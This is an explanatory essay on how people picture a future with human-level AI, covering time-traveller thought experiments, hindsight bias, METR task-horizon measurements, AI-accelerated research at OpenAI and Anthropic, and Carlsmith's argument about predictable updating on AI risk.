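# Imagining a world with machines as capable as people, and why the future is pictured as the present

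## The question and the tools for imagining it

For decades people have tried to work out what would happen if someone built machines that could do whatever people can do. Nobody has seen such a world, so much of the work consists of disciplined thought experiments. Writers imagine a visitor arriving from the past, a device that copies skilled workers, a century of discoveries made in ten years, or aliens landing. They use these exercises partly because they suspect that people otherwise picture the future as the present with a few additions.

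Someone asked to picture 2046 in a world with machines as capable as people might describe today's office with a better assistant in it. She imagines that she still has her job and her desk, and that the assistant now writes good drafts of her reports.

The problem is mostly the word "assistant". If the machine is as capable as she is, it can do both its own job and hers, and the picture doesn't explain why she is still there, or why the firm runs one machine per desk and not four hundred. The picture also keeps everything around the machine the same, although almost nobody expects the rest of the world to stay unchanged for twenty years. She may also be extrapolating from the wrong part of the technology. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) pointed out that the year's largest advances had come in coding tools that most people never use, while improvements to ChatGPT made little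 difference to the average user, whose questions it already answered well enough.

Still, she may be right. The Turing test, in its popular form, asks whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation, and people talked about that milestone for decades as if it would divide history in two. Then machines passed it, and OpenAI, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), remarked on how much daily life "just kept going". Anyone who had predicted in advance that talking machines would leave the office looking much the same would have done well. (OpenAI went on to complain that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search, so the company's own essay supplies evidence for both views of the 2046 office.)

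### What "human-level" leaves open

A human-level machine is a system that can do the work of a skilled person in nearly all cognitive tasks, at similar or lower cost. The definition excludes physical work unless a writer adds it, so a machine that can't carry a chair could still qualify. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, loosely for something close to this. Transformer noted that by the end of 2025 some people were already applying the term to Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic.

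A superhuman machine does better than the best people. Chess programs have long been superhuman at chess, so the word means little unless the task is specified. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. AI could have such effects without matching people in every field, since a system that was brilliant at biology and engineering but hopeless at everything else might transform the economy. A human-level machine might also exist for years and transform very little if governments barred it from most jobs.

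"Nearly all" is a demanding standard, and current systems do not meet it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November update on how the company's researchers use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), put the agents' unaided success rate at 79% for monitoring the training of new models. The rate was 35% for launching those training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Such uneven ability would be unusual in a human engineer.

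A machine that matches people at some task may still cost ten times as much, work twenty times as fast or run as ten thousand copies. These differences could shape the 2046 office more than the match itself.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of why one assistant per desk is too few to picture, though its agents are well short of human-level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, puts its research staff's use of agents by mid-August 2026 at 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives 5.7 for October. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, and over a tenth had at least sixteen.

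The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Hours of running time measure activity, as The Rundown AI notes, and are weak evidence of whether the output was any good.

AI's effect on the speed of work is even more uneven. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a successful researcher who said that on well-chosen tasks AI does in thirty minutes what would have taken him hours. It also cites a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down.

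### One sentence in five forms

People make claims like "machines that can do AI research will make AI research go faster" in at least five forms, which need different kinds of support.

| Form | What it is | The sentence in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | An imagined case, specified in advance, from which someone draws a conclusion without carrying it out | Suppose that tomorrow every AI laboratory has a thousand machines as good as its best researcher, and nothing else has changed. Does a year's progress still take a year? |
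| Analogy | An inference that because two things are alike in some respects, they are alike in a further one | Spreadsheets took over the arithmetic and accountants finished sooner. Machines are taking over the coding, so researchers will finish sooner. |
| Scenario | A story of one way events could run, in order and with the details filled in | In spring 2031 a laboratory hands its experiments to machines. By autumn it releases a new model every month, and by winter it has run short of chips. |
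| Forecast | A claim about what will happen by some date, ideally with a probability | There is a 40% chance that by the end of 2030 machine researchers will have tripled some laboratory's rate of progress. |
| Conditional claim | A claim about what would follow if something happened, with no commitment on whether or when it will | If machines can do all the work of AI researchers, AI research will go faster. |

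The dates and the 40% are made up. Only the forecast can be checked on a set date. Someone who thinks such machines are two centuries away can still accept the conditional claim, because refuting it would take a case in which the machines exist and research does not speed up. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, made a famous claim of this type in 1964, which Toner and colleagues quote. He said that an "intelligence explosion" follows once somebody has built a machine smarter than people. His claim gives no date, so the passage of time alone does not count against it.

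A different weakness of analogies is that two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same one. In the table, the spreadsheet supports the idea that research will speed up. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, people who found the prospect mundane used the same comparison to argue that software has long been taking over pieces of skilled work, and this is more of it. The analogy cannot settle which view is right, so someone has to argue about which resemblance matters.

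The thought experiment in the table is also what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called an intuition pump, because it is built to draw out an intuitive judgement. Most people will feel that a thousand extra geniuses must speed things up a lot. But "nothing else has changed" means that the laboratory has the same number of chips as yesterday and the geniuses have to queue for them, which makes the answer much less obvious. Since a small change in the set-up moved the intuition, there is reason to check the set-up before trusting the answer.

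Scenarios are easy to mistake for forecasts, especially when they include dates. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes extremely capable AI arriving within a few years. In November 2026 two commentators compared it with events, using different measures, and reached opposite verdicts. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that it greatly overestimated the length of task that AI can complete in real work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, looked at the speed of research and found events running several months ahead of the scenario.

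### Why the question is no longer remote

Until recently, this could seem like a question for a later century. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that people still set the priorities and judge the results, and that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. It also aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast.

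Anthropic was more cautious that month and did not claim a sustained doubling of its pace. According to Mowshowitz, its technical report on the model Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

That position lasted about six weeks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published its assessment on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR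 called this share very uncertain. METR's number differs from Anthropic's published ones partly because METR counted models that Anthropic had not yet released.

The 1.9 figure deserves some weight, but it has real problems. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress there may not carry over to messier work. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. In an informal poll, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR sensibly treated that as very weak evidence, since a company whose staff really did twelve times the work ought to show more than a doubling. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with much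 of the report and wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

OpenAI's figures from the same month differ. The company estimates that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, although researchers were also changing which tasks they handed over. Yet OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the capability index, iXBT reports, compared with the 14 a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. That is about a sixth faster, far less than a doubling. Naam adds that the length of real task OpenAI's agents can handle at a demanding 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June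 and October than popular extrapolations implied.

AI probably speeds up AI research at one leading company at least, though nobody outside can check by how much, and people still choose what to work on. That is some way from a human-level machine, but close enough that what would happen if one were built has become a practical question for the people who run AI companies and for anyone who might regulate them.

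Toner and colleagues found no consensus among their experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. They warned that new measurements might not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how research works. Someone who thinks research is limited by ideas will interpret the same success rate differently from someone who thinks it is limited by chips. Both rely on a picture of how the future goes, whether or not they have examined it.

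An imagined case might improve those pictures, depending on whether it corrects a real error and whether it adds information or only vividness.

Psychologists have reported several biases that could make people expect the future to resemble the present. But the woman with the better assistant might have good reasons for her answer, and if she does, correcting her for bias would leave her worse off.

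Suppose she works through the case of the thousand machine researchers and notices that she had been assuming one machine per job. That is new information, which she can write down and check. A good film on the same subject might shake her just as much without giving her anything to write down. Philosophers disagree about how an imagined case can teach anything, since it involves no new observation. The person imagining it is badly placed to judge whether they have learned something, because a vivid picture and a new piece of knowledge can feel much the same.

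## Showing the present to someone from the past

In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published on the illustrated blog Wait But Why in January 2015, Tim Urban has the reader take a time machine to 1750, bring a man back to 2015 and show him around. The man sees cars on a highway and talks to people who were across an ocean that morning. He watches a match being played a thousand miles away, hears music that someone played fifty years earlier and follows a blue dot that marks his position on a map. Urban thinks "surprised" is too weak a word for the man's reaction and that he might actually die.

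The man gets jealous and wants a visitor of his own. He goes back the same number of years, to about 1500, and brings someone to 1750. This visitor learns some astonishing physics and has to redraw his map of the world, but the shock of ordinary life in 1750 doesn't kill him. To find someone the shock would kill, the man has to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming, and fetch a hunter-gatherer who has never seen a city or an ocean-going ship. If the hunter-gatherer wanted to do the same, a guest from 24,000 BC wouldn't be impressed. He would need someone from more than 100,000 years earlier, whom he could show fire and language.

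Urban calls the span that kills the visitor a Die Progress Unit, or DPU, and gives it three values.

| Visitor's time | Host's time | What is new to the visitor | Length of one DPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 years before the host | 12,000 BC | Fire and language | Over 100,000 years |
| 12,000 BC | 1750 | Cities, empires, ocean-going ships | About 12,000 years |
| 1750 | 2015 | Cars, aircraft, telephones, the internet | A couple of hundred years |

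The spans shrink, so Urban concludes that change is speeding up. He explains this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which more advanced societies advance faster because they have more knowledge and better tools. In the essay, which ChatGPT Lab's *AI革命* reprints beside a Japanese translation, Urban forecasts that if Kurzweil is right, the world of 2030 might stun people as much as 2015 stunned the man from 1750, and the world of 2050 might be barely recognisable. In a later talk, which Knowledge at Wharton wrote up, Urban used George Washington as the man from 1750 and Leonardo da Vinci as the guest who survives the shock.

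### What the Die Progress Unit measures

Urban chose the dates himself. 1750 falls just before the industrial revolution and 12,000 BC just before farming, so each of those visitors steps across one of the largest changes in history. The oldest value is looser still, since people controlled fire long before 100,000 BC. (Correcting that would make the acceleration look steeper, so the error doesn't help Urban's case.)

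A more serious problem is that the whole industrial era falls within a single unit. The three values support the claim that change sped up after farming and again after industry, but they can't show whether it has sped up since 1750, which is what a forecast for 2050 needs. If the host lived in 1900, he would have railways, telephones, anaesthetics and electric light, and a visitor from 1650 might well die of shock at seeing them. That would make the DPU 250 years. The exercise can't determine whether a visitor from 1900 would die in 2015. If he would, the next unit is at most 115 years. If he has seen enough machinery to cope, it is longer than that, and might be no shorter than the last one.

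Suppose the visitor dies if his host's technology is a hundred times as advanced as his own, or some other fixed multiple. If technology grows at a constant percentage rate, each DPU then takes the same number of years, so DPUs get shorter only if the rate rises. The DPU from 12,000 BC to 1750 took about 13,750 years and the one from 1750 to 2015 took 265, so the average rate must have risen about fiftyfold. For Urban's forecast of another DPU between 2015 and 2030 to hold, the rate would have to rise roughly eighteenfold again.

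World economic output is a crude stand-in for technology, but at least people have tried to measure it. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a post on the Golden Gate Institute for AI's blog Second Thoughts, uses a graph of output over two thousand years to argue that the percentage growth rate has been rising. A reader replied that on a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth is a straight line, the graph looks like several straight pieces, and that it has been straight since 1950. Both can be true, because growth sped up enormously over the long run but has not visibly done so within living memory. This fits Urban's account of the past, but the recent trend gives his forecast little support.

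Shock is also an odd unit of measurement. It depends on the visitor (Leonardo may have been less easily shocked than the average Florentine), and it has no obvious connection with improvement. A Roman from AD 100 who returned to Rome five centuries later would find much of the city empty and be horrified by its decline. Vaccines and clean water have saved a great many lives, but a visitor shown a small bottle and a tap would have little reason to be shocked.

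In May 2023, a reader of Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, imagined the reverse trip, arriving in 1776 with only what he knew. He thought he could teach people about germs, sanitation and perhaps ether, and build an electromagnet. He knew that penicillin came from mould but not how to isolate it, and he could sketch a transistor but not make the materials for it. Much of the difference between 1776 and 2023 is accumulated know-how of this kind, which nobody can point out to a visitor on a tour.

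The man from 1750 might survive a tour of a church service, a criminal trial and a pub. Urban's guide shows him machines instead, most of which are older than they seem. A guide in about 1960 could already have shown him highways, television and jet airliners, played him old recordings, and told him about general relativity and nuclear weapons. The blue dot on the map, the video call and the internet are among the few items on Urban's tour that depended on developments in the following half-century.

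### From 1890 to 1955, and from 1955 to 2020

A fairer test would compare two journeys of equal length, taking one American from 1890 to 1955 and another from 1955 to 2020. If change accelerates steadily, the second traveller should find the change harder to cope with.

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that many of the changes that transformed American daily life could happen only once. In 1890, most American homes had no electricity, people carried water in and waste out, and horses hauled goods through the cities. By 1955, the ordinary house had electric light, running water, a refrigerator, a telephone and a car outside, and doctors had antibiotics. After about 1970, Gordon argued, progress was fast mainly in entertainment, communication and information processing, and much slower in food, housing, transport and the rest of life. Tyler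 Cowen, another economist, had argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that, apart from the internet, material life in America was not so different from the 1950s. A traveller from 1955 could cook dinner in a 2020 kitchen and, after working out how to use the key, drive the car.

The film *Back to the Future* sends a teenager from 1985 to 1955. In his essay, Urban argues that a teenager from 2015 would be far more out of place in 1985, which he describes as a time before personal computers, the internet or cell phones. That description is partly wrong, since Apple had been selling the Macintosh for over a year when the film came out. But he is right that a teenager who organises her whole social life by phone would be badly lost.

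The disagreement is largely about what to count. Another of Noahpinion's readers calculated that renting a given amount of computing power had become 260 billion times cheaper since 1974, and no improvement in refrigerators comes near that. Others mentioned childhood leukaemia, which was once almost always fatal and is now largely treatable. Yet a reader born in 1973, whose Canadian community had no landline telephones until 1991, thought his grandparents had seen more change between 1901 and 1951 than he had in his own half-century. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, but they cover the range of sensible answers.

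Gordon's case is also about the United States. A traveller from Seoul in 1955, two years after the Korean War, would find Seoul in 2020 at least as strange as an American from 1890 would find the United States in 1955. An American from 1955 who visited 2020 might be more startled by whom people can marry, or by who is in charge at work, than by any device.

On balance Gordon seems right about the American household, which is enough to break the smooth pattern. Urban could reply, following Kurzweil, that progress comes in S-curves, with slow growth, then a spurt, then a levelling-off before the next technology takes over. In 2015 he thought that the years since 2008 had been fairly quiet and that a new spurt might be coming. That was a good guess, given AI's progress since then. But S-curves make the claim that progress is accelerating very hard to refute, because any slow decade can be explained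 as the flat part of a curve unless someone says beforehand how long a flat part may last.

### The visitor from three years ago

The visitor can also be one's own past self. The woman who pictured her office of 2046 with a better assistant could bring her March 2023 self forward and show her the AI of March 2026. This avoids several of the difficulties with the man from 1750, because the visitor really existed, her standards were close to her host's, and someone could in principle look up her opinions about the future.

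She also has something to count in. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers and their colleagues proposed the 50% time horizon: the time that people typically take over tasks which an AI model completes half the time. They had skilled people do the tasks and timed them. They then ran each model on every task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

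p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, the model would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a task-completion time horizon of 3.5 minutes in the revised estimates that METR (2026) published in January. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model evaluated in March 2026. That is at least 274 times as long, which means the horizon doubled on average at least once every four and a half months over those three years.

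METR later found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the visitor had known this in 2023 and expected the trend to continue, she would have predicted a horizon of about two hours by March 2026. That would have seemed far-fetched at the time, but the actual horizon was at least eight times as long.

The 2026 value is given as "at least" because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Placing the 50% point on the curve requires tasks on both sides of it, some that the model mostly finishes and some that it mostly fails. The tasks in the original suite ran from one second to 16 hours of human time. When a model does well even on the longest tasks, the point lies somewhere past the end of the data, and its estimated position depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The 2026 value is therefore a lower bound and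 can't support a precise growth rate.

Later readings haven't fixed this. METR said its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Poleg expects to update *The Task Horizon*, his chart of METR's estimates, every month, but at the start of September its latest observation was still from April 2026.

The visitor might also take "16 hours" to mean more than it does. The figure refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model works. The model still fails about half of the tasks at that length, so it doesn't follow that a firm could hand it two days of anyone's job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all the tasks come from software engineering or research, while AI's abilities differ greatly between kinds of work. If the woman writes reports for an insurance company, she would have to show her visitor some reports as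 well, because the horizon is evidence about other kinds of work.

Second Thoughts applies the same exercise to a lifetime, from 1950 to 2025, with stops every 25 years. In 1950 computers couldn't play a decent game of checkers. By 1975 rule-based programs showed some promise in medical diagnosis, though nobody used them in practice. By 2000 a machine had beaten the world chess champion and speech recognition was becoming practical, and by 2025 AI could hold an educated conversation on any subject. The even spacing is an improvement on Urban, who placed his stops at dramatic changes. But the achievements at each stop still had to be chosen, and the ones chosen are impressive. A list of what AI couldn't do at each date would be a useful addition.

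### What people remember having expected

The woman can't bring her past self to the present. She has to rely on her memory of what she thought in 2023, and she already knows how things turned out.

In 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth ran a study much like the past-self exercise, reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974). Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes for each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Two weeks to several months after the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their answers, or reconstruct any they had forgotten. Finally, the students marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

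About three quarters of the 116 students who completed both rounds tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For things that hadn't happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close to chance.

The students misremembered their predictions in a way that erased surprises. They believed that 10% of the outcomes they had originally given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. Of the outcomes they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed hardly any had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people with such memories will see little reason to improve their forecasting, and so will go on being surprised.

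The idea for the Nixon study came from earlier experiments in which Fischhoff varied what people knew. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes giving students 150-word accounts of obscure events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group wasn't told the outcome. Each of four other groups read a final sentence giving a different "true" ending, so most of these students read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. On average, those who hadn't been told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

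Telling people to ignore what they knew barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students had to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and the average gain was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the ending, and the gain was 8.7 points. Knowing the result also changed which facts looked important. Readers who had learned of a British victory gave more weight to a line about the officers learning caution after early defeats.

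*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), closely repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 study concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. The large, close replication probably deserves the most weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the exact effect sizes as settled.

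A shift of about ten points is also smaller than talk of hindsight often implies. Someone who thought capable AI was impossible won't remember having been sure of it. The shift matters most for events people thought unlikely, because those are the ones that surprise them. If in 2023 the woman gave AI a 3% chance of doing day-long software tasks by now, but she remembers giving it 13%, an outcome that would have astonished her will seem only mildly surprising. The bias appeared to grow with time in the Nixon study, and three years is far longer than any gap in that study.

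### How achievements become ordinary

Even with a perfect memory, she might feel little when she looks at the AI of 2026, because of habituation. People judge novelty against what they had last month, and once a machine does something every day, they stop noticing it. Hindsight bias is a mistake about what one used to believe, whereas a habituated person can remember exactly how impossible a thing once seemed and still be bored by it.

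People also change what they call AI. Urban cites John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956, as complaining that as soon as AI works, "no one calls it AI anymore". If people use the name only for what machines still can't do, AI will always seem to have achieved very little.

It is reasonable to get used to a refrigerator, but a mistake to take the absence of wonder as evidence that not much has changed. Second Thoughts describes a future full of robots and artificial scientists, then allows that it might feel natural to people who experienced it day by day. If so, how a period feels at the time is a poor guide to how much is changing, because a quiet decade and a revolutionary one could seem equally normal to the people living through them.

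Written records of old reactions preserve the surprise that people lose as they get used to a technology. In May 2023 another of Noahpinion's readers, who taught robotics to homeschooled children, described a weekend in which ChatGPT wrote about a hundred lines of code for a student's drawing robot in thirty seconds. He estimated that a project that would have taken 20 to 40 hours now needed only three or four hours of debugging. He was thrilled, and added that novelists and poets were probably safe for a long time. In 2026, few programmers would find a hundred lines of unfinished code remarkable.

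Records like this can also preserve mistakes that reflect the enthusiasm of the time. A commenter in the same thread shared a sonnet by ChatGPT on why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and called it a functional proof. The proof fails because the poem cuts the triangle in two and adds up the right angles along the cut, which are not angles of the original triangle. Someone who relied on their memory of the thread might recall that AI could already prove theorems in verse in 2023.

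The past-self exercise needs predictions that the past self wrote down, because people who made predictions can still misremember them as closer to what happened. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had never made predictions to reconstruct what they would have said, and these students leaned towards the known outcome about as often as those who had made predictions. The researchers could detect the bias only because they had kept the first questionnaires.

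A usable record gives the task, the date and the probability, and includes things the writer expects to stay the same. In March 2023 the woman might have written that, by March 2026, AI had a 3% chance of completing half of a set of day-long software tasks, her firm had a 10% chance of halving its staff, and she had a 90% chance of still writing her own reports. Without the last two predictions, she would later compare only the things that had amazed her, much as Urban's guide shows the man from 1750 only the machines.

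Tasks that AI fails are also worth keeping. The father of a Second Thoughts reader wanted to transcribe a pile of handwritten documents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, returned random letters, while Google's Gemini 3, from late 2025, transcribed them accurately enough to be useful. Because he had the same documents both times, he didn't need to remember how impressed he had been.

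## What past surprise should do to present belief

Suppose the woman with the better assistant finds a note from March 2023 in which she gave AI a 3% chance of managing day-long software tasks by now. Later somebody tells her that by 2046 nobody at her firm may be writing reports. She is about to laugh when she remembers the note. Written out, her second thoughts go like this:

1. My past self would have found the present absurd.
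2. I judge the future in the same way as that past self did.
3. So my sense of absurdity is a poor guide to what will happen.

The note records what she thought at the time, so she doesn't have to rely on a memory distorted by hindsight bias. But it covers only one prediction, and being surprised doesn't mean she judged badly. Of a hundred things that a good forecaster puts at 3%, about three will happen. To show that her judgement was off, she would need many such notes, with ten or twenty of every hundred events she put at 3% having happened.

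She should also count the surprises that point the other way. Her 2023 self might have found it just as absurd that machines could do such tasks while the same people sat at the same desks. Surprise at how little has changed is a reason for her to expect less change.

It is harder to say whether she still judges the way she did. Three years of watching AI may have corrected or overcorrected her. Her mistake was also about how fast AI would improve at programming, while whether an insurance company will make a machine responsible for its reports depends on regulators and customers. She may have been a decent judge of those all along.

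Even if she grants both premises, the conclusion depends on how often absurd-sounding predictions fail, which she can't learn from her surprises alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2023 she had considered 1,000 predictions about 2026. Of the 100 that came true, 30 had sounded absurd to her, as had 600 of the 900 that failed. She could point to 30 absurd-sounding predictions that came true. But they would be under 5% of all the predictions that had sounded absurd, whereas 19% of the rest came true, so her sense of absurdity would have been quite a useful guide.

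The real figures could differ, but most specific absurd predictions must be false. People can describe any number of bizarre versions of 2046 that exclude one another, and at most one can happen.

So the argument only removes an objection. If she had been treating "that sounds mad" as close to a disproof of the prediction of an office without report writers, she has to stop and judge the prediction on the other evidence. The argument doesn't make the prediction more likely, because "You would have laughed at 2026 too" defends every other strange prediction equally well, including the ones that contradict this one.

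### Accepting something and feeling it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reversed the exercise in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). In his version, a person asks what her future self will think of things she already expects to see.

He writes about the risk that AI with goals its makers didn't intend causes an existential catastrophe, though the reasoning applies to any claim. He had noticed that when a company releases a new model such as GPT-4, people who weren't worried about the risk become much more worried. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But if they knew that a better model was coming, they could have worried earlier.

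Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about the risk from AI in 2013. Later the arguments persuaded him, but he felt nothing. When he asked how to picture AI killing people, someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group, answered "whirling knives". At the time he took his lack of feeling as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, partly because feelings can lag behind knowledge even when nobody doubts the facts. A recruit may say that the trenches will be horrible and still be shocked by them. Everyone knows that they will die, but a patient who sees the scans seems to learn it again.

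Carlsmith caught himself doing the same with AI. A friend said that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he agreed. Some months later, researchers put 25 AI agents into a world like the game The Sims, where the agents hosted a Valentine's Day party. When he saw a picture of it, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. But he had already been nearly certain that someone would build such a thing, so the picture gave him almost no new information.

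He advises people to ask how worried they will feel when the expected machines arrive, and to be that worried now. This improves on the argument from past surprise, which shows the woman only that her reactions are unreliable. If she can predict how she will react to evidence she can describe, she has a number to compare with the one she holds today.

### Today's probability and tomorrow's

The check uses a basic rule of probability. Let H be a claim and E a piece of evidence that she may or may not see. Then

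P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

H comes true either with E or without it, and the formula adds the probabilities of these two cases. A consistent reasoner who learns E moves to P(H given E). So her probability for H today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gives an example of breaking the rule, taken from the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Accusers treated it as proof of guilt if the accused fled, and also if she stayed, because they said the devil had detained her. If they expected to become more certain of her guilt whatever she did, they should either have been that certain already or have admitted that her behaviour was not evidence.

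Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody at her firm will be writing reports by 2046. She also thinks it 80% likely that within three years she will see AI write reports as good as hers, and says that seeing this would raise her estimate to 30%. Her estimate today should then be at least 0.8 × 0.30, or 24%, even if not seeing such reports would lower it to zero. If not seeing them would lower it to 5%, her estimate today should be 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 25%.

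Her three numbers are inconsistent, so she has to work out which one is wrong. She could raise the 10%. She could lower the 80%, her chance of seeing good machine reports, to at most a third. Or she could lower the 30% and conclude that seeing such reports should take her no higher than 12.5%. That last choice would be reasonable if she realises that her firm employs her mainly because somebody has to take the blame when a report is wrong.

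More generally, nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability for something will rise x-fold. This is a demanding constraint for people with very low probabilities. Carlsmith's example is David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk who once gave a figure of 0.00002%. Someone with that probability should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that they will ever see evidence that raises it above 0.2%. (Thorstad later came to think his figure was too high, and he doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound at all.) The constraint applies equally to people who are nearly certain of disaster, who should be very confident that they will never become much more hopeful.

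Carlsmith had made the mistake himself. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. He was in effect predicting that when he saw machines better than people at science and strategy, he would be 92% sure that things would be fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

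He also describes what such a mistake could cost in a bet. Someone says that if the next model turns out to be alarmingly clever, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She therefore agrees to sell, in that event, a $100 ticket on catastrophe for $30. The clever model arrives, she finds herself at 50%, and she has to part with a ticket that she now values at $50 for $30. (Collecting on this particular bet would be difficult.)

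There is a limit to how much anyone should read into these numbers. In a dialogue Carlsmith invents, one person badgers another for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The second person says one in 10^50, then one in 10^40, and the first replies that he should have thought such a change less than a billionth likely. But neither of them had learned anything about potatoes in between, and neither number was a considered belief. The example also shows that some absurd claims stay absurd, however often the person who hears them has been surprised before.

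For similar reasons, he thinks people whose old estimate was bad should say "oops" and change it. Someone who keeps her new estimate low to make the old one look reasonable misunderstands the purpose of consistency.

### Changes that a consistent person can expect

The rule restricts only the average change in belief, but people often take it to forbid more. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise. The 99% chance of a one-point rise is balanced by a 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

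Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example that is closer to the dispute about AI. A boat is drifting down a river, and the passenger thinks it 80% likely that there is a waterfall ahead. If there isn't, she will pass a sign saying so. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. She puts her chance of dying at 8% now, and she thinks it 80% likely that she will soon put it at 10%, because she will have passed the place where the sign would be and seen nothing. So a person can reasonably expect to become more worried about something that she thinks probably won't happen. Someone who thinks that human-level machines are likely, and that the danger from them is small but hard to rule out beforehand, is in much the same position. But seeing no sign justifies only the two-point rise that the passenger foresaw, not a jump to 50%.

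The probability of a claim with a deadline tends to fall over time instead. If the woman thinks her firm might dismiss its report writers at any time before 2046, each year that passes without this happening should lower her probability slightly. If the firm does dismiss them, her probability will rise to 100%.

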